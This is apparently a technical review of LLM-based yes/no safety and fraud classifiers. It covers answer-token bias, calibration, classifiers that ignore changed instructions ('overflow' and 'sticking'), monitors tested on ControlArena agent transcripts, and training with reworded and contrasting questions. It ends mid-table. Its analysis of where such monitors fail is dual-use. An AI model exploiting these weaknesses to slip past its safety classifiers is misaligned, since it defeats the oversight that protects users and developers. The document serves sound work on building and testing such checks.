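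Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, had a total bias of −0.91 in the ordinary yes/no format. The word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21, so listing "no" first would have reduced the total to −0.49. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in that format, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label expressed it. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the ordinary format. A model that seems balanced with "yes" and "no" can therefore be biased with another pair of tokens. The questions were moral dilemmas, and models may be easier to sway on these than on a question like whether a message asks for help with fraud.

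### Questions with the opposite meaning

*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested yes/no questions reworded with synonyms, antonyms, and weaker and stronger phrases that seek agreement. Models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms, and many answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Some of these tendencies existed before the models learned to follow instructions, and later training did not fully remove them.

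*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* shows that accuracy depends on exactly how a question is reversed. The paper tested 29 models, which answered immediately where their settings allowed it. Overall accuracy was 71.0% on questions that began "Is it true that…?", 58.4% on "Is it false that…?", and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?".

The word "not" caused many of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but on only 17.5% of the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to ask for confirmation, so "yes" can reasonably mean "yes, it is correct". Part of this failure may therefore come from the question's wording, and developers testing reversed questions should avoid this form.

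With enough versions of a question, almost any model will contradict itself at least once. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models to interpret 138 scenarios, using nine versions of each question, including negations and a reversed answer order. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario combinations, the model gave both judgments across the nine versions. This is a flip rate of 99.6%, though a typical pair of versions could disagree much less often.

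### Removing a constant bias

If a bias adds the same amount to every log-odds score, developers can estimate that amount and subtract it. One way to estimate it is to run the prompt with an input text that has no content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* traces this method to Zhao and colleagues (2021).

Suppose the fraud classifier receives "N/A" as the message and gives "yes" a probability of 0.15 and "no" a probability of 0.45. Its score is log(0.15/0.45) ≈ −1.10, even though "N/A" contains no evidence either way. If a real message gets 0.30 for "yes" and 0.50 for "no", its score is −0.51, and the classifier doesn't flag it. Subtracting the "N/A" score gives a corrected score of −0.51 + 1.10 = 0.59, so the classifier now flags the message.

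Other methods estimate the bias from the model's average output on a batch of real texts, which can go wrong when one class is rare. Suppose harmless messages score −4 on average, fraud requests score 4, and 5% of messages are fraud requests. The average score is 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 4 = −3.6, and subtracting it moves the typical harmless message from −4 to −0.4, almost to the threshold. The average is this low mostly because fraud is rare, and only a batch with known, balanced labels would avoid the problem.

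A third approach asks the question under both assignments. If the bias towards "yes" is b, the score for "yes" over "no" is h + b under the usual assignment and −h + b under the reversed one. Half the difference is:

[(h + b) − (−h + b)] / 2 = h

Combining the model's results under the original and reversed token assignments removes the bias toward one token without having to estimate its size. This takes twice the compute, and it works only if the model follows the reversed assignment, which a fine-tuned classifier might not do.

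A constant bias can come from the word, the position or the verdict. Calibration removes the sum, so a service that always uses the same prompt doesn't need to separate them. When the answer tokens change, however, the part due to the word changes too. Similarly, fine-tuning on "1" and "0" doesn't directly correct the bias between "yes" and "no", so a fine-tuned classifier could rank messages well with new tokens and still need a new threshold. Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections rarely transferred between formats, which suggests estimating the threshold separately for each pair of tokens.

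Calibration can't fix a mapping that has failed in other ways. In Liu's experiments, where all the examples had the same label, an accuracy gap of 40 percentage points remained after calibration.

### Choosing an output format for training

Developers also have to choose which outputs to train on. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, trained Mistral-7B with three output formats on two patent classification tasks. In one task, each patent belonged to exactly one of five classes, while in the other it could belong to several of 14 categories. Each model used the same format in training and testing, so the experiment compares formats but doesn't test a switch between them.

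| Output format | F1, one of five classes | F1, any of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| Full names | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| List in JSON | 0.850 | 0.838 |

Yousefiramandi and Cooney attribute the very low scores on the second task to parsing. The models often answered with a single letter or a comma-separated list, and the scoring program couldn't read many of these answers and counted every unreadable one as wrong. They don't report how many answers this affected. A single letter can also be a real classification error, because if a patent belongs to three categories, even a readable one-letter answer misses at least two of them.

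The two kinds of failure are easy to separate when each text has one correct class:

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

An accuracy of 0.60 could come from a model that always gives a readable answer and is right 60% of the time, or from one that gives a readable answer 65% of the time and is right in 92% of those answers. The first model needs to get better at the task, while the second needs a better parser or a fixed set of allowed outputs.

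On the five-class task, the difference between letters and JSON was still almost 0.10, and parsing is a less obvious explanation there. With 400 test patents, a difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of patents alone. But the comparison used only one trained model per format, and elsewhere in the paper some training runs failed while others with identical settings succeeded. The result is a good reason to compare formats before choosing one, but it doesn't show that JSON is generally better. Parsing failures can't occur in a yes/no classifier that compares the probabilities of two tokens.

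Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tried a design without answer tokens. They attached a small classification layer to the model's representation of the last token and trained it together with an adapter. In paired tests, this did about as well as training the model to write the label, with no reliable difference on either task. Such a classifier has no bias towards the word "no", but prompting can't switch it to other labels, because training fixes which output stands for which class.

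## Classifiers that ignore a changed question

The paraphrase tests that Choi and Martin and Roger ran can't detect a classifier that ignores its instruction, so researchers also have to change the instruction's meaning. The best-known early experiments of this kind predate ChatGPT.

### Training under the wrong instruction

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. They wrote more than 30 instructions, many of which deliberately did not describe this task. They trained each model on 4 to 256 labelled examples with a single instruction, then tested it on new sentence pairs with the same instruction. The label always depended on whether the second sentence followed from the first, even when the instruction asked whether the text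 was in French.

These are the median accuracies for T0, an early model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions, but not on this task.

| Kind of instruction | Example | After 32 examples | After 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 0.755 | 0.830 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 0.760 | 0.823 |
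| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this French?" | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| None | The two sentences alone | 0.697 | 0.724 |

Webson and Pavlick found no practical difference between instructive and irrelevant instructions in any model they fine-tuned. T0, for example, learned as well from a remark about zoning as from a proper description of the task. The result was the same for GPT-3, which received 16 examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

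Most of the models did much worse without the extra text, so they did not ignore it entirely. But its form sometimes mattered more than its meaning. The irrelevant instructions put the second sentence in quotation marks followed by a question mark, as a real question would. Removing this punctuation substantially lowered the accuracy of T0 and of ALBERT, a small older model.

When a model is trained under the instruction "Is this French?" with labels for a different task, training pushes it to learn the different task, because only that lowers the loss. The experiment shows that the meaning of an instruction did little to speed up learning, but it doesn't show how a model trained under a correct instruction would respond to a new one.

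The results without training examples are more troubling. T0++, a larger relative of T0, scored 78% when the instruction asked whether the text was grammatical, the same score it got with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick varied the answer tokens separately from the instructions and found that the tokens mattered more. With ALBERT's best instructive prompt and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" meant that. T0 learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" than from an instructive one with "cat" and "dog". The prompts didn't say what each token stood for, so the models had to learn the assignment from the training examples. A prompt that states a reversed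 assignment would be a different test, because the model would only have to follow it.

### The same instructions given to people

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 504 online participants, counting only each person's first answer so that learning the task couldn't affect the results.

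They also improved the test by making it directional. For every misleading instruction, they chose sentence pairs for which the question as asked and the entailment question had opposite answers. For example, one passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the instruction asks whether the passage shares many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is "yes", but someone judging entailment would say "no".

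People still judged entailment when the instructions were irrelevant. When the text between the sentences was a complaint about inflections in English, they agreed with the entailment label 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Part of the earlier finding therefore doesn't indicate a fault in the models, because judging whether the second sentence follows from the first is a sensible guess when the prompt contains no question.

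When given misleading instructions, people mostly answered the question they were asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not consistently. When the instruction asked whether two texts had the same meaning, GPT-4 judged entailment on all five test examples.

A small pilot experiment in the same paper is closer to fine-tuning. Students answered 32 questions under one instruction, and some were told after each answer whether it matched the entailment label. One student judging paraphrases soon switched to entailment. Two others had an instruction about grammar, and one worked out the real task while the other never settled on a single rule. So people, too, will abandon an instruction when feedback contradicts it. When a real classifier is trained, the feedback agrees with the instruction, so it doesn't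 push the model to abandon the instruction, but it doesn't push the model to keep using it either.

### Overflow and sticking

Newer models perform better before fine-tuning. Martin and Roger's Qwen3 model, for example, could initially detect whether a user was French. Fine-tuning it to recognise cyber harm caused two failures, which they call *overflow* and *sticking*.

Overflow occurs when the classifier applies a broader criterion than the prompt states. After training on cyber harm, the classifier also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation when asked only about cyber harm. Sticking occurs when the classifier keeps answering the question it was trained on after the prompt changes. When the prompt asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those in training, the classifier still answered "yes" for the harmful ones.

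The training data help explain the overflow. The negative examples were requests for security education, defensive measures and authorised testing. None was a harmful request of another kind, so "is this harmful?" and "is this cyber harm?" had the same answer for every training example. The wording of the criterion may also have contributed. The cyber-harm prompt that Martin and Roger print begins "Block requests seeking to harm systems or people", which could reasonably include a request for help with a chemical weapon. If they used this prompt in training, some of the overflow may come from applying it as written.

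Sticking is harder to excuse, because no reading of "Is the user French?" makes a phishing request a "yes". A small calculation shows how the same change to a model can cause sticking and improve its consistency under paraphrase. Suppose that training adds 6 to the log-odds score of every fraud request and subtracts 6 from the score of every harmless message, whatever the prompt asks. For a fraud request in English, the scores might be:

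| Question | Correct answer | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this message ask for help with fraud?" | "yes" | 1 | 7 |
| The same question, reworded | "yes" | −1 | 5 |
| "Is this message in French?" | "no" | −4 | 2 |

Before training, the model answers the two fraud questions differently and the French question correctly. After training, it answers both fraud questions correctly but gets the French question wrong. A real adapter's effect would depend somewhat on the prompt.

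Martin and Roger show the size of both failures only in charts of log-odds scores, so the number of wrong answers is unclear. They also describe only one completely changed question, so their result shows that sticking can happen but not how often it would happen with other questions.

They did not see sticking when they moved the cyber-harm classifier to ControlArena's transcripts of AI agents at work, and they attribute this to how much the transcripts differ from the training conversations. Changing the question and the texts together can therefore hide the problem. This transfer is also weak evidence that the classifier used its new prompt, because a classifier that had learned to flag anything harmful would also tend to flag dangerous actions by an agent, and so might do well on ControlArena regardless of the prompt.

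### Repair through general instructions

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures, and performance on the original classification task fell only slightly. For this second stage, Martin and Roger took prompts from an open collection of instruction data and replaced its answers, which came from various GPT models, with answers written by the Qwen3 model they were about to train. Training on the GPT answers would also have taught the classifier another model's style.

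This choice affects what the second stage does. Let p₀ be the starting model's distribution over answers and p the distribution of the model in training. If the answers are samples from p₀, the expected loss is:

E[−log p(answer)] = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

H(p₀), the entropy of the starting model's answers, is constant. KL(p₀ ‖ p) measures how far the new distribution p has moved from the original p₀, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So on these prompts, the second stage trains the model back towards its behaviour before classification training.

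A partial return could be enough to repair sticking. In the fraud example, if the second stage removed half of the change of 6, the three scores would be 4, 2 and −1, and all three answers would be correct. The ranking of messages under the fraud question would barely get worse. So if sticking disappears, the classifier may be relying more on its instruction, or its bias towards the old task may just have become too weak to override a clear new question. In the second case, it might still stick when the new question is difficult.

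Developers could test this explanation with little compute by skipping the second stage and halving the adapter's contribution, from W + BA to W + 0.5BA. If this fixes sticking as well as the second stage does and lowers performance by the same amount, the instruction data contributed little beyond weakening the adapter.

Shuffling the two kinds of data together is simpler but works less well, because the loss is averaged over tokens. A classification example contributes one answer token, while the instruction examples had about 4,000 each. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 instruction examples, or 3,000 tokens with about 800 million.

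A single training step is just as lopsided. In a batch of 64 classification examples, each answer token makes up 1/64 of the average loss. After shuffling, a typical batch of 64 contains about one classification example and 63 instruction examples, which have about 252,000 answer tokens between them. The classification token now makes up roughly 1/252,000 of the loss, almost 4,000 times less than before, so the model learns very little from each classification example even though it still trains on all of them.

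Doing all the classification training first avoids mixed batches, but the model may forget the classification task during the much longer second stage. Classifiers trained on ControlArena forgot little. At all three model sizes, training on classification and then on instructions gave results comparable to classification alone, and clearly better than shuffling the two together. The gain lasted much better in the largest model than in the smallest.

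Martin and Roger also kept the data mixed and multiplied the classification loss by 125. This was effective too, even though 125 is far below the factor of 4,000, so full compensation doesn't seem necessary. They report this result only for performance on ControlArena, so it's unclear whether the weighted mixture also prevents overflow and sticking.

### A probe that fails on paraphrases

Researchers can also look for a learned distinction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A *linear probe* predicts a class from a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

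In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models, one on correct answers to questions about common misconceptions and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. Probes then classified activations by the version that produced them. On the original questions, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. The results were similar whether the rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed the sentence structure or translated the question into another language and back.

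This result concerns the probe, not the models' answers, so it does not contradict the evidence that fine-tuned classifiers handle paraphrases well. Zolfaghari does not report whether the models' answers changed when the questions were reworded. A model trained on incorrect answers could consistently get every paraphrase wrong while a probe fitted to the original wording failed to detect the errors. There is also no good evidence that the models use the direction the probe found. Adding it to the activations while a model wrote its answers had no clear effect on the share of incorrect answers and often made the text degenerate into repetition.

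The drop is also puzzling because the same kind of probe reached 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and philosophy. These differ from the original questions much more than a paraphrase does, so dependence on wording should have lowered its scores there too. Zolfaghari acknowledges that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings, because the original computing environment was lost. A direction fitted to one pair of adapters might not suit another.

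In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained pairs of adapters on random data unrelated to whether answers were correct, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The direction the probe found had little overlap with the one for incorrect answers. Still, near-perfect separation of two fine-tuned models is weak evidence that a probe has found a concept. This matters most to developers who use a probe as the classifier, and they should test it directly on paraphrases.

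### Single-purpose classifiers and new criteria

The harm from ignoring an instruction depends on the classifier's job. A fraud filter that always runs with the same prompt is never asked whether a message is in French. If training has put the right concept of fraud into its weights, it can ignore the prompt without harm. Stability under paraphrase is then little more than a convenience, and the developers should concentrate on varied input texts.

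Overflow can hurt even a single-purpose classifier, since it produces wrong answers to the original question. For example, a cyber-harm filter might also flag requests about chemical weapons. This might not matter if the service blocks every kind of harmful request, but the extra flags are false alarms if it sends flagged messages to fraud investigators or counts them for a report on cybercrime.

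Other classifiers are supposed to accept criteria that their developers have never seen. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that check an AI agent's actions against a user-supplied policy of 1 to 100 rules. The same action can break one policy and comply with another, so a classifier that relies on a concept fixed in its weights will be wrong for some users, however good that concept is.

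Some fine-tuned models respond poorly to new criteria. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested Auto-J and Prometheus, two open models fine-tuned to grade chatbot responses. On a dataset of toxic messages, Auto-J's accuracy was 87.4% with an instruction about toxicity and 87.7% with its original, general instruction. For Prometheus, the figures were 77.1% and 81.2%. Results were similar on three datasets about false claims. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models had lost their general ability to understand instructions.

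That claim is too strong for Auto-J, because the specific instruction raised its accuracy at comparing responses for safety from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues didn't run these tasks on the models from before fine-tuning, so some of the insensitivity may predate the fine-tuning.

More recent evidence comes from image filters. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a test of 2,000 cases from only 265 images, by pairing each image with several policies. A medical service might allow nudity that a children's service would block. All but three of the images appear with both verdicts, so a model that ignores the policy should get about half of the cases right. The *policy shift score* gives credit only when a model handles such a change of verdict on the same image correctly. These are averages over familiar and new policies, on a scale from 0 to 100:

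| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

The specialised safety filters Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 scored near zero, as a model that judged the image alone would. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of similar size, did about as badly, so the filters may have been unable to apply such detailed policies even before their safety training.

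PolicyShiftGuard-7B is a fine-tuned version of that same Qwen model, and its training data included the same images under policies that lead to opposite verdicts. Its score rose from 4.8 to 72.1, and it scored 70.4 on policies that were not in its training data. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model ignore its instruction.

Standard safety benchmarks can miss the problem. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the Llama Guard models are trained and tested within the same list of harm categories. Martin and Roger, however, cite the original Llama Guard as a model that generalises to criteria not seen in training. Even a test on a new harm category can be too easy, because a classifier with overflow will flag the new category whether or not it uses the new criterion.

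A more demanding test keeps the texts close to the training data but changes the question so that the correct answers differ. For a fraud classifier meant to accept new criteria, the developers could ask whether each of a set of ordinary fraud requests mentions a bank, or whether its writer is French. They could then ask only about fraud on harmful requests unrelated to it, and count how many the classifier flags.

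## Training on one wording or on many

Developers can try to prevent these failures by varying the instruction across training examples. They can reword the same question or ask different questions about the same text, and these two methods teach a classifier different things.

### Does a single training prompt make a model depend on it?

The argument for training on varied wording often starts from the claim that a model trained on one fixed prompt comes to depend on it. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue that adapting a model to a task often makes it less robust to changes in the prompt. Their remedy is *prompt-agnostic fine-tuning* (PAFT). They had several language models write a large pool of prompts, used 400 of them for training and kept 50 for testing. During training, the program draws one of the 400 at random, uses it for a few steps and then draws another.

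They tested this on multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The comparison models trained on a single prompt, which was either written by a person or selected for its performance. Wei and colleagues also tested the model before any training, and the claim depends on that comparison. The spread below is the standard deviation of accuracy across test prompts, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks:

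| Training | Average spread |
|---|---|
| None | 8.38 |
| One fixed prompt, depending on the prompt | 3.51 to 4.78 |
| PAFT | 1.57 |

Training on one prompt reduced the spread by 43% to 58%, so it made the model less sensitive to wording, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The table does support the weaker claim that training on many prompts reduces sensitivity further. Some of the reduction from a single prompt probably came from learning the task and its answer format.

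At least three of the 50 "unseen" test prompts also appear among the training prompts, according to the sample lists in the paper's appendix. Three prompts are too few to explain the gap between 1.57 and 3.51 unless the other models did exceptionally badly on them, but the lists are only samples, so the full overlap could be larger. The test prompts also resemble the training prompts in style, which gives PAFT an advantage it might not have with prompts from real users.

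Better evidence for the original claim comes from agents in text-based games. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small models to do household tasks and find objects in a grid. These agents resemble classifiers in that they choose from a fixed list of actions by comparing the actions' probabilities.

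Aissi and colleagues wrote four versions of the prompt with the same information. The first puts each item on its own line, the second changes the order, the third adds tags around each item and the fourth is ordinary prose. They trained some models on the first version only and others on all four. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, averaged over the four versions. The number in brackets is the p-value of a test for differences between the versions. A value below 0.05 suggests that the success rate depends on the version.

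| Task and model size | No training | Trained on one version | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 78 million | 0.28 (0.0007) | 0.80 (0.0001) | 0.88 (0.99) |
| Household, 780 million | 0.38 (0.99) | 0.83 (0.045) | 0.87 (0.99) |
| Grid, 78 million | 0.25 (0.0001) | 0.38 (0.0003) | 0.49 (0.53) |
| Grid, 780 million | 0.41 (0.99) | 0.63 (0.0015) | 0.85 (0.99) |

Before training, the larger model did about equally well with every version of the prompt. After training on one version, its success in both games depended on which version it was given, so training on a single prompt does seem to have created this dependence. The smaller model's success already varied between versions before training. We can't tell from the p-values whether it varied more afterward, because they measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

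Even so, training on one version of the prompt also improved the agents' performance with the others, though by much less. On the household tasks, both Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with their training version. With other versions, the success rate fell by about 30 points in the worst cases, to roughly 60%. Before training, neither model exceeded 45% with any version.

Aissi and colleagues may have found more dependence than Wei and colleagues partly because reordering a prompt or adding tags changes it more than paraphrasing one sentence does. Another possible reason is that an agent has to choose well many times in a row, which magnifies small differences. If a task takes ten steps and any mistake makes it fail, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step succeeds in 90% of attempts, while one that is right 96% of the time succeeds in only 66%. Real agents can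 recover from some mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. It doesn't arise for a yes/no classifier, which makes only one decision per text.

How sensitive a model is to wording before fine-tuning may matter most. PAFT's model was very sensitive at first, as were Choi's smallest search-relevance models, and all of them became less so. Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters performed evenly across prompts before fine-tuning and unevenly afterward. If a model's performance already varies little between prompts, training on one of them can't make it much more consistent, and any extra gain on that prompt widens the spread. This would also fit Choi's mixed results for larger models, though nobody has tested it directly.

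### What extra wordings teach

A loss that says nothing about consistency can still reward it. Suppose a fraud request appears in training under two wordings, with log-odds scores s₁ and s₂ for the correct answer. If we count only the preference between the two answer tokens, the average loss is:

½ [log(1 + e^(−s₁)) + log(1 + e^(−s₂))]

With scores of 3 and −1, the loss is 0.68. With a score of 1 under both wordings, the average score is the same but the loss is only 0.31. The function log(1 + e^(−s)) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so for any given average score the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. For small differences, the extra loss is approximately:

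½ · p(1 − p) · (variance of the score across wordings)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the threshold and less than 0.01 when p is above 0.99. Training therefore penalizes differences between wordings most for borderline texts, where they are most likely to change the class. Scores of 4 and 8 are as far apart as −1 and 3, but replacing 4 and 8 with 6 would reduce the loss by less than 0.01. A classifier trained this way can still give quite different scores under different wordings, as long as it is confident under all of them.

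Training on one fixed instruction includes no such term, so any improvement on other wordings has to carry over from what the model learned under that instruction. The experiments above suggest that a lot does carry over, but that training on more wordings helps. In the conference version of *PAFT*, Wei, Ou and colleagues (2025) report 7% higher accuracy on unseen prompts than standard methods, on benchmarks that now include mathematics and tool use. They also report answers 3.2 times faster, but a classifier that compares two probabilities after a single pass wouldn't gain this speedup, because it doesn't generate a long answer.

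How far the benefit extends depends on how much the training prompts differ. In the table for Aissi and colleagues' agents, the models trained on all four versions were tested on those same four, so their even performance shows only that they learned each one. On a fifth version with different section names, a different order and an extra tag, the average success rate in the household tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.77 for the smaller Flan-T5 model and from 0.87 to 0.80 for the larger one. Both drops were statistically significant, though only just for the larger model. After training on four prompts, these agents still could not handle every new layout as well as the ones they had seen. PAFT's 400 prompts may do better because a new prompt is more likely to be close to one of them.

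In these games, the models trained on all four versions of the prompt never quite matched the best success rate of a model trained and tested on one. Aissi and colleagues suggest that adapting to several formulations is harder than adapting to one. Developers whose prompt never changes might reasonably accept more sensitivity to wording in exchange for a better result on that prompt.

Training on several versions also barely changed the models' internal representations. Aissi and colleagues compared the representations of the same game situation under different versions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. For the smaller model on the household tasks, the average was 0.38 before training, 0.38 after training on one version and 0.37 after training on all four. Different situations written in the same version had a similarity of 0.99. The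 models trained on four versions acted consistently even though their representations still grouped prompts by format. Similar answers therefore don't require similar representations, and measuring representations can't replace testing the answers. Aissi and colleagues also tried a loss that pulls the representations together, which belongs with the methods that reward agreement directly.

### If there is only one wording, which one?

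Many developers will still train on one instruction, and the wording they choose can affect abilities they don't test. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and then another. They kept the first task's instruction the same throughout. For the second task, they used either the original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length, which gave 21 versions of each model. They tested every version on both tasks and on a third that it wasn't trained on.

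All 21 versions did about equally well on the second task, but their scores differed greatly on the earlier task and the unseen one. The most extreme example was Llama-2-7B-chat learning to summarise product reviews. Its score on the earlier task was 65% lower with one paraphrase than with the original instruction, and 91% higher with another, a difference of 156 percentage points. On the unseen task, the largest difference was 110 points. These are percentages of the score with the original instruction, so small changes can look large when that score is low.

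The paraphrases that preserved performance on the first task also tended to help on unseen tasks, but this alone doesn't prove that the wording was responsible. If one training run happened to change the model less than another, the resulting model would probably do better on all other tasks, whatever the prompt.

A second result is more convincing. Before training on the second task, Shi and colleagues measured the model's loss on that task under each wording. Training with lower-loss wordings tended to do less damage to other tasks, and the loss predicted this damage better than the other signals they tried, such as the prompt's length or readability. Because the loss was measured before training, chance events during training can't explain the correlation. A plausible explanation is that a model needs to change less when the prompt already leads it towards the right answers.

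This check takes little compute for a yes/no classifier. The developers of the fraud filter could write 20 instructions, run the untrained model with each on a few hundred labelled messages, and compare the average loss. The instruction with the lowest loss would be the best one to train on, if the result carries over to classifiers.

Shi and colleagues tested each model on the second task only with its own training prompt, so their results don't measure agreement between wordings. Two models can do equally well on their own prompts and respond very differently to a third prompt. The result is more relevant to failures like sticking, because a classifier that keeps more of its other abilities is presumably better at answering a new question. Shi and colleagues did not compare a single well-chosen instruction with a varied set such as PAFT's.

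### Why rewordings are not enough

Training on reworded instructions teaches a classifier to answer consistently, but, like testing on rewordings, it doesn't penalize a classifier that ignores the instruction. Suppose a classifier assigns the same probability p to "yes" for a certain fraud request, whatever the instruction. If every training instruction asks about fraud in different words, the correct answer for that request is always "yes" and the loss, −log p, can fall to zero. Four hundred paraphrases therefore do no more than one to make the model use the question, and they may even discourage it, because the wording now varies in ways that never affect the answer.

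This changes when the same fraud request also appears with the question "Is this message in French?" and the answer "no". If the two questions are equally common, the average loss of a classifier that ignores them is:

−½ [log p + log(1 − p)]

If half the questions about a text have the answer "yes", a classifier that ignores the question can get the loss no lower than log 2 ≈ 0.69, which it reaches by always putting a probability of 0.5 on "yes". To do any better, it has to use the question. Using the question lowers the loss less when one answer is much more common. If only one in ten questions has the answer "yes", a classifier that ignores the question can get the loss down to 0.33 by always putting a probability of 0.1 on "yes".

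Contrasting questions leave one more shortcut. If "yes" always means that the harm named in the question is present, the classifier can look for the topic of the question in the text and ignore the rest of the sentence. Reversed questions, such as "Is this message free of any request for help with fraud?", make that strategy fail. The following table shows which rules still fit the training data perfectly:

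| Training data | React to one exact prompt | Judge fraud, whatever the question | Say "yes" if the topic named in the question is present | Answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Many rewordings | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rewordings and contrasting questions | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Rewordings, contrasting and reversed questions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits |

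To add contrasting questions, the developers can reuse their fraud requests with other questions whose answers they know. But each question needs some texts where the answer is "yes" and some where it is "no". Otherwise, the classifier could learn to answer "no" to every question about French, regardless of the text.

Martin and Roger trained each classifier on one question, so their training data had no such contrasts, and their cyber-harm classifier showed both overflow and sticking. The image filter PolicyShiftGuard was trained on the same images under opposing policies and learned to follow new policies well. Both results fit the argument, but the systems differ in too many other ways to show that the contrasts caused the difference.

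### A classifier trained on all three

*Shieldstral* describes a classifier whose training data combine rewordings, contrasting questions and reversed questions. The data contain about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.4 million texts rewritten by a language model, and 4.5 million examples that involve images.

The rewordings cover every part of the prompt. For each public dataset, a language model wrote several versions of the general framing, and each training example uses one chosen at random. For each of 11 broad areas of harm, a separate pool has five versions of the yes/no question for user messages and five for responses. The conversation format also varies, so the same exchange might use the labels "Human" and "AI" in one example and tags in another. Each harmful example can appear several times with newly sampled wording, which adds variety and raises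 the share of "yes" answers.

That second effect is useful because contrasting questions produce far more negatives than positives. A threatening message violates one or two criteria and complies with dozens of others. The duplicates restore some balance, which also increases the loss of a classifier that ignores the question.

For the contrasting questions, the developers pair a harmful text with a question it matches and with others it doesn't. A text that promotes violence but contains no hate speech gets the answer "yes" for violence and "no" for hate speech. A text attacking one group can also appear with a question about another group. The contrasts are finer in the 4.4 million generated examples. A language model rewrites a harmless text to show one kind of harm but not a closely related one, and writes a question about each. For example, a text urging someone to set a place on fire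 while the people inside are asleep appears once with a question about physical violence and the answer "yes", and once with a question about a related category and the answer "no".

The categories form a hierarchy, so a text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it. The training data include questions about those broader categories, with the answer "yes". A classifier that answered "yes" only when the question named the text's narrow category would get these questions wrong, so it must distinguish broader categories from neighbouring ones.

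For the image data, a language model wrote about 2,000 questions for 14 categories, and about 30% of them are reversed, like "Is this image safe from violence?" The description of the text data doesn't mention reversed questions. The text data does include questions about whether an assistant refused a request, so "yes" doesn't always indicate harm there either, but this is different from asking about the same harm in both directions.

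*Shieldstral* is less convincing on strictness. The framing can specify a strict, moderate or lenient judgment, which the paper presents as a way to learn a suitable boundary for each dataset. But the level depends on the dataset, with strict framings for attempts to trick a chatbot and lenient ones for ratings of response quality. A model could therefore apply the usual boundary for each kind of text while ignoring the word "strict". As with contrasting questions, the training data should include borderline texts under both strict and lenient framings, with different answers, so that the classifier learns to follow the requested level.

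### Scores on new criteria

To test how well the classifier adapts, its developers designed a second set of categories with different names and boundaries. The main measure is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged texts that really match the question, with *recall*, the share of matching texts that the classifier flags. The next table gives the results on a validation set for successive stages of training. The last column is not in the paper but follows approximately from the other figures, and the row for a classifier that always says "yes" is likewise a calculation:

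| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-matching texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
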